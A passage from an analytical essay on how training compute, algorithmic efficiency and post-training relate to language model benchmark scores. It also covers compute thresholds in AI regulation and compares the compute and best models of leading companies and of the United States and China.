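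The paper's summary gives the share as 80–90% at the frontier, meaning the highest scores in each period. The underlying results are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

Compute accounts for 32% of the differences in score among many models, including a large number of similar size. The 80–90% is the share of one leading model's score that the regression attributes to its exceptional amount of compute. Similarly, floor area might explain only a third of the differences in house prices across a country, because location and condition vary so much, yet account for most of the price of one enormous house. The 32% is the relevant figure for predicting the score of a model picked at random.

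The frontier shares also depend on where the counting of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce the 77% and 88% if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP. With a start at 10^22 FLOP, they would give about 52% and 81%. The change between the two models avoids this problem, because any common starting point cancels out. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% after the correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression divides that rise as follows:

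| Source of the change | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute, about 5,000 times higher | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Difference between the developers | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

The extra compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's models usually do for their compute, while Llama 2 70B scored higher than Meta's usually do. This result depends on the compute coefficient. At 0.47, the figure for larger models, the extra compute would contribute about 1.7, or two-thirds of the rise.

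A model's compute, release period and developer don't closely predict its score. For the ten major developers, Mertens and colleagues measured the differences that remain between models from the same company after accounting for compute and release period. A model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than a model at the 10th. A factor of 41 corresponds to log₁₀(41) × 0.79 = 1.27 in log-odds, enough to move a score from 50% to about 78%. If the regression predicts 50%, the middle 80% of such models would score roughly between 35% and 65%, assuming the errors are symmetrical. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gap in efficiency was 186-fold.

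### Predicting what is attainable

Some of this variation comes from post-training, which follows the initial training on text. A developer can do it badly or aim it at skills that a given test doesn't measure. Compute may therefore more reliably predict the best score a model could reach than the score it gets.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate that upper limit from about 7,000 model checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they fit a ceiling that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed:

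ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. The curve starts near y₀ for models with little compute, rises, and levels off near y₀ + L. To keep the curve close to the best models' scores, the fitting method penalises a score above it 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile because the highest score can be a fluke. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on a reasoning test and 48% on difficult mathematics. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they note that such isolated results can come from training too closely on the test or from leaked questions. If they had drawn the curve through the maximum scores, this one model would have set the estimate of what anyone could achieve.

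They then checked whether the ceilings held for later models. They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted each ceiling on one period and tested it on the next. Their estimates for a pretraining budget of 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of even a low estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, vary widely by test:

| Test | What it covers | Ceiling at 10^24 FLOP | Did the ceiling hold for later models? |
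|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Yes |
| MUSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Mostly, after an early rise |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |

"Yes" means that the share of later models at or below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old ceilings again held on most tests. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the gains came mostly from models trained with a lot of compute.

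The ceiling based on training compute was meant to exceed the scores of 98% of later models. Averaged over all six tests, the share of models under it missed that target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. These are errors in the share of models covered, not in test scores, so a small error doesn't show that the ceiling predicts scores closely. A ceiling of 100% for every model would cover all of them and miss the target by only two points, even though it would predict nothing about their scores.

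A second measure, the penalty used to fit the curves, also increases when the ceiling is too high. On later models, it was 21% lower for the ceiling based on compute than for the flat one. Knowing a model's compute therefore improves the estimate of what score is attainable, but only modestly. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so it doesn't show that the curves can forecast the scores of a much larger model.

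A regulator deciding which models to examine may only need to know the score that a model with little compute is unlikely to exceed. The regulator has to keep updating this ceiling for skills such as mathematics, where better methods keep raising it. A customer choosing between two models needs their actual scores, and both could be far below the ceiling.

Compute also seems to predict general ability better than particular skills. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six scores to three underlying factors that captured about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. A combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index may therefore follow compute more closely than many single tests do.

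### Estimated compute, saturated tests and reasoning models

Both studies depend on compute figures that developers often don't publish. Mertens and colleagues took estimated parameter and token counts for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6), is probably several times too high. Denain and Wu's upper estimates for its final run imply about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. With that figure and the same coefficient, compute would contribute 2.2 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B, or about 1.7 with Denain and Wu's lower estimates.

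Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute contributed most to progress at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. This matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion parameters for each of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, but the model uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token, so its training compute was closer to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute would account for about 0.5, instead of 1.5, of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3. The conclusion that compute dominates is therefore much weaker for this pair of models.

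Of the 809 models, 770 derive from 211 base models, so the sample also has fewer than 809 independent data points. Many are variants with the same pretraining compute. Comparing them can show how much post-training matters but adds little evidence about the effect of compute.

Compute stops predicting scores once a test becomes too easy. Zhang and colleagues found that extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on five of the six tests in an older set. They suspect the tests were too old or their questions had leaked into training data. In a smaller set of leading models, scores still rose with compute on difficult science questions but not on two mathematics tests. Scores can level off because a test has no harder questions left, even if the models are still improving.

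Most of the evidence also predates the dominance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses while answering. Adding them to the analysis barely changed the shares across all models, but progress at the frontier then appeared less dependent on training compute.

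Reasoning models also receive additional training through reinforcement learning, and its effects are hard to extrapolate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two curves relating test scores to the compute used in this training. One rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the other levels off. Both fitted the observed scores well but gave different forecasts for longer training, and the more accurate curve varied by test and training run.

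## Why does the same amount of compute yield different abilities?

Developers have found better methods and better data, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses these and other GPT models to estimate that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

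### Effective compute

Effective compute expresses a model's training in terms of what older methods would have needed:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute older methods would need to produce an equally capable model. Suppose a developer uses the same 10^25 FLOP to train a new model each year while methods improve 3-fold a year. Multiplying compute by the efficiency gain gives an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^25 after two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that, in practice, training compute for the largest models has also grown, by about 5-fold a year, while efficiency has improved roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. Effective compute would therefore have grown 10- to 30-fold a year.

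To see what this does for ability, Ho, Denain and colleagues fit a simple equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It relates a model's capability score, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The scores are on a different scale from the published Epoch Capabilities Index, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The central estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Better methods add about 0.3 a year with no extra compute.

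By these figures, a developer that never exceeded GPT-4's compute could have raised its best score from 1.60 in March 2023 to about 2.2 two years later, roughly the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models' scores actually rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods would account for a little over half of the progress. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with most of the progress at the frontier, and they found a smaller shared efficiency gain of 7.5-fold over the whole period they studied.

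### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied only pretraining. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running openly available models and removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute.

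| Estimate | What became cheaper | Yearly gain | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining a language model to a given level | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running an open model at a given test score | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training a model to a given combined score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Matching a score that an earlier model reached | 16–60× | 2–200×, around his overall guess of 20× |

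Ho, Denain and colleagues reach the 6-fold estimate in four steps. First, they measure how much the score rises with compute among models that share the same methods and data, which gives k = 0.168. They then subtract k × ln(F) from every model's score, which leaves b. Next, they measure how fast b rises among the most capable models, which is 0.297 a year. Finally, they convert this rise into the equivalent increase in compute, e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6-fold a year.

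The first step is the weak one because it relies on only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations give yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold because its k is only 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20. A low k raises the estimate both by attributing more of the improvement to methods and by increasing the compute needed to match a given improvement through scaling alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and are more suspicious of its result than of the other two.

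They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which lowered the yearly gain to 2.7-fold. This approach probably attributes too much of the gain to compute, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Another approach is to measure how quickly compute falls among models with similar scores. Its estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Small samples can make these estimates absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

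The older 3-fold estimate is also questionable because it assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a critique that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The essay's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, though it says this guess could easily change.

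### Catching up is easier

Scher took a series of score thresholds on a combined index of ten tests. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median of these lines shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling 16-fold a year. He also calculated an average, weighted by his own judgement of which thresholds were most informative, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

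A developer trying to match an earlier model's score has advantages that the first developer lacked. It knows the score is possible, may know some of the methods, and can train on the earlier model's answers. Scher therefore separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier, where nobody yet has a better model to learn from. A catch-up estimate can help predict how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, but using it to forecast what the largest developers will achieve next would probably overstate those developers' progress.

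Scher's individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter on the post argued that this spread showed that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the result was largely due to two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim about those two models.

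Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That is a tenfold gain in training efficiency, equivalent to about 40-fold a year. However, the two models' abilities were very close before the final stages of training. The newer model also produced many more tokens while answering, which made it more expensive to run, so higher costs for users offset some of the saving in training.

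### Gains that depend on scale

All of these yearly rates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

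Most of the smaller improvements saved a similar share of compute at every scale, and their savings overlapped. The separate gains from the changes, including the move to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but using the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, and found a total gain from better methods of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. A university laboratory with little compute may therefore have benefited far less from a decade of better methods than OpenAI or Google did.

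This also makes it harder to separate efficiency from hardware. If a method saves more compute at larger scales, a developer can measure rising efficiency every year by training larger models, without inventing anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. As these models get larger, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but stays at 2-fold compared with an ordinary Transformer.

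The 3,360-fold total is uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters and they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. It is also only about 15% of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the same years. Ho, Denain and colleagues accept that efficiency gains may depend on scale, but they had too little data to test this.

Better data may explain some of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if training efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, its training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design alone could produce such a gain. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has mattered much more than most changes to the algorithms. This is worth taking seriously because, as Epoch points out in its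 essay, models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Methods that need larger scale can't easily explain that improvement.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

Counts of training compute usually add pretraining and post-training together, which treats a FLOP as equally valuable in both. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, is a counterexample. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, using additional compute equal to less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. OpenAI has not confirmed either point. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5.

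Epoch says that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. If the coefficient from Mertens and colleagues' 809 models also applies to GPQA Diamond, 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% by about half a percentage point, after a correction for guessing among four options. By the same rough calculation, reaching 77% through pretraining alone would take more than 100 times as much compute.

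Some of o1's improvement also comes from the extra computation it uses on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a similar jump during training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the model's pretraining.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can hide much more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Suppose a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^24 to produce examples for a student, which itself took 5 × 10^24 to train. The work behind the student's ability then totals 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. To match the student, a developer without access to the teacher may need about 20 times the compute counted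 in the student's own training.

Developers also use existing models to write training data. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, an unusually high share. Training and running the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning can also take a lot of compute. According to Epoch, the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

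Users can get more ability from a trained model by letting it work longer or giving it tools. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better when it had tools, with no additional training. Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a much more capable programming assistant by connecting it to outside tools and databases. Two companies can therefore get quite different abilities from the same model.

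Whether the extra running cost matters depends on the use. Scher cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so running costs would hardly deter a serious attacker. The commenter who challenged his estimates replied that costs matter for ordinary economic work.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning training.

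Epoch illustrates the saving by supposing that GPT-4.5 took roughly $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining and the same spending on post-training, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures aren't estimates of what GPT-5 cost, and the size of the pretraining saving varies between tests.

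OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, since Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming. Epoch therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

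GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was trained with less compute. With their central estimate of k, closing that gap through scale alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so its growing hardware budget was consistent with a better model.

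Training compute also grew slowly for most other leading models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much as it did. Epoch expected this slow growth to end because reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of compute. Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold every few months while it was a small part of the total, but not once it rivalled pretraining. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The GPT-6 models that followed scored highly, but better methods could also have produced those scores, so they don't show whether the prediction was right.

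### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have nevertheless used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Biden's executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. The state adopted the 10^26 figure a year later in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

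Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP count also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Parameter count isn't the same as compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more text, but the example does show that size is an unreliable guide to ability.

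Her objections to the details are harder to answer. A developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set. The rules she examined were also unclear about how to count a product that passes each request through several models, each below the threshold. And a single threshold may burden models that serve many languages, because each additional language takes more compute.

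*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, agrees that compute is an imprecise measure of risk. It defends a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with tests of the model to follow. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Because training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Using compute to decide which models to test answers Hooker's complaint that it can't measure how dangerous a model is. But a dangerous model below the threshold would never be tested, and distillation and reasoning training make such models more likely.

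Both sides want thresholds to change over time, but there are good arguments for moving them in opposite directions. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, regulators must lower the threshold. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024. To keep covering every model as capable as one trained with that much compute then, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by June 2026 if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, or 2.8 × 10^23 if it grew 6-fold. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, no compute threshold would be workable.

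Epoch AI's projections support the opposite conclusion, since more models pass any fixed threshold every year. Lowering the threshold would add far more models. In May 2025, Epoch had already counted at least 324 that were likely above 10^23 FLOP.

Whether a legal compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The threshold needs to fall, and eventually be replaced by a different test, if the law is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, but it needs to rise if the law is meant to examine the most advanced models each year. Hooker's proposal, which suits the second purpose, would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year and combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index.

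## Do the companies and countries with the most compute have the best models?

A single model's training compute excludes the compute used in the experiments that made the model possible. A company's total compute includes it, so comparing companies is in some ways a fairer test of how hardware affects what models can do.

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 and the best model each company released in the next four months. All the scores come from one edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI. The brackets show 90% intervals.

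| Company | Compute, million H100-equivalents | Best model, January–April 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Spark | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) |
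| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) |

The two rankings are almost the same. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Google DeepMind is second in compute and third in score, and Anthropic is third in compute and second in score, so each has a d of 1. The other three have a d of 0. The squares of d add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

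### How much five companies can prove

Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a random order would reach that about 4% of the time. The result depends on the choice of months, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly good evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates compute for December 2024, which allows the same calculation for a year earlier.

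| Compute estimate | Models released | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January–April 2025 | 0.6 |
| December 2024 | January–August 2025 | 0.1 |
| December 2025 | January–April 2026 | 0.9 |
| December 2025 | January–June 2026 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | January–August 2026 | 0.6 |

The correlation falls in both years as the period gets longer. This may be because the compute figures go out of date, since OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Companies also divide their compute differently. xAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2024, but its Grok 4 had the second-best score by August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels both estimates speculative.

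The companies' ranks by compute are uncertain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind could have had 2.0 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI 1.6 million, Meta's laboratory 1.3 million and Anthropic 1.1 million, all within Epoch's intervals. With those values, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for January–April 2026 and from 0.6 to 0.1 for January–August. If Anthropic instead had slightly more than Google DeepMind, the January–April correlation would be 1.

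The differences in compute are also too small to explain the differences in score. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Training with 2.8 times the compute adds about 4 points on the index, based on the estimate of k from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are used to convert between the two scales. GPT-5.5 Pro beat Grok 4.20 by almost 10 points. Better methods could explain the rest, as could xAI's low utilisation if it lasted.

 

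Epoch AI marks 23 models since March 2023 as the best of their kind on release, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all of them, and those were the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025. A developer may need a great deal of compute to lead, even if the amount doesn't determine how the leaders rank. Anthropic is a partial exception. It set records in 2024 but ended that year with an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Meta's laboratory.

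### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took a narrow overall lead in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, though an earlier edition of the index had OpenAI's model ahead by 0.3 points. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

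How far Anthropic trailed OpenAI in compute depends on the measure. At the end of 2025 it had 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI, but over the year it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests the two figures may differ because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for its chips, many of which were designed by Amazon and Google.

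OpenAI also needs more of its compute than Anthropic does to serve its roughly one billion users. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, while Anthropic used about 60%. If those shares held for the hardware each company had in December, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development and Anthropic had about 710,000, or 82% as many. Anthropic's disadvantage in developing new models was therefore probably smaller than its disadvantage in total compute.

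Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total and a third more than OpenAI used. But its best model of early 2026, Muse Spark, scored 9 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher than Muse Spark almost five months before Muse Spark came out.

Meta uses much of its hardware to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch assumes that about three-quarters of the 2.3 million were running and that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of those (range 33% to 80%). The laboratory would then have had about a million, including a little rented capacity, which fits its fourth place much better.

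Even so, compute doesn't explain Meta's results in 2025. By the end of 2024, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its most advanced models. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133.0. That was about the same as DeepSeek-V3, released just over three months earlier, and 14 points below OpenAI's o3.

### Owners and users

Ranking the five by the chips their companies own would be badly misleading. Google comes first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, followed by Meta and SpaceX, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none and tie for last. The correlation between chips owned and the scores from January to April 2026 is about −0.56, which, taken literally, would mean that owning chips makes a company's models worse.

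The reason is that the two developers with the best models in those months rented their hardware, partly from competitors. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, so part of Google's fleet helps train and run models that compete with Gemini.

Besides leasing Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, SpaceX has agreed to lease 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and has signed a contract with the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Together the three companies' contracts are worth about $2.3 billion a month.

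By mid-2026, SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of them remained available to SpaceXAI. The Google contract takes away roughly another 280,000, although SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2. Crediting SpaceXAI with all the compute its parent owns would therefore overrate it and underrate two of its rivals.

Even estimates of how much compute a company uses depend on which hardware is counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch leaves that hardware out of OpenAI's total. Epoch includes the equivalent hardware in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch estimates that these choices could change either company's figure by 10–25%.

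### Good models also bring in compute

A company with a good model attracts customers, and their money pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

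Investors also pay for chips, and they judge companies partly by their models. Epoch AI records that in December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, which meant outside money would cover more than half of its costs. But Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for disciplined spending.

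The correlation between compute and scores is hard to interpret because companies with better models can earn more and buy more compute. Suppose one company's better methods add 5 points to its models' scores. Its models sell well, so it buys three times as much compute as a rival, which adds about 4 more points. An observer who sees a 9-point lead and three times the compute might attribute all 9 points to the hardware, more than twice what it contributed.

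Comparing compute in December 2025 with models released in the following months doesn't show that more compute produced better models. OpenAI's earlier models helped pay for the hardware it had that December, and the staff and methods behind those models also helped produce the next ones. Compute and model quality would therefore be correlated even if the extra hardware had done very little.

A company may also buy more compute because its models are behind, which makes the correlation understate the effect of compute. After Llama 4, for example, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI and promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Among these five, however, the feedback from revenue is probably stronger, so the correlation more likely overstates the effect.

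### The United States and China

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, because American export controls limit China's supply of chips for reasons other than the quality of any one company's models. The difference in compute is also much larger.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the American share of the world's installed AI compute at more than 70%. China and every other country share the rest, so the United States must have at least 2.3 times as much as China, and probably much more. China's exact share is harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

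Smuggling makes China's compute harder to estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Amazon planned to receive about that value of Nvidia racks each month in late 2026, so smuggling through Malaysia alone wouldn't change the overall comparison.

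The gap in production is wider still. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. For 2028, the estimates are 11 times the memory and 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times the total output. The gap in installed computing power between the two countries is smaller than this gap between manufacturers, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips.

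Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. H100-equivalents reflect only peak speed, so they probably overstate how useful China's domestic hardware is.

The gap in test scores is much smaller. This table uses the same edition of the index to show how much later each Chinese model came out than the first American model to score at least as high.

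| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

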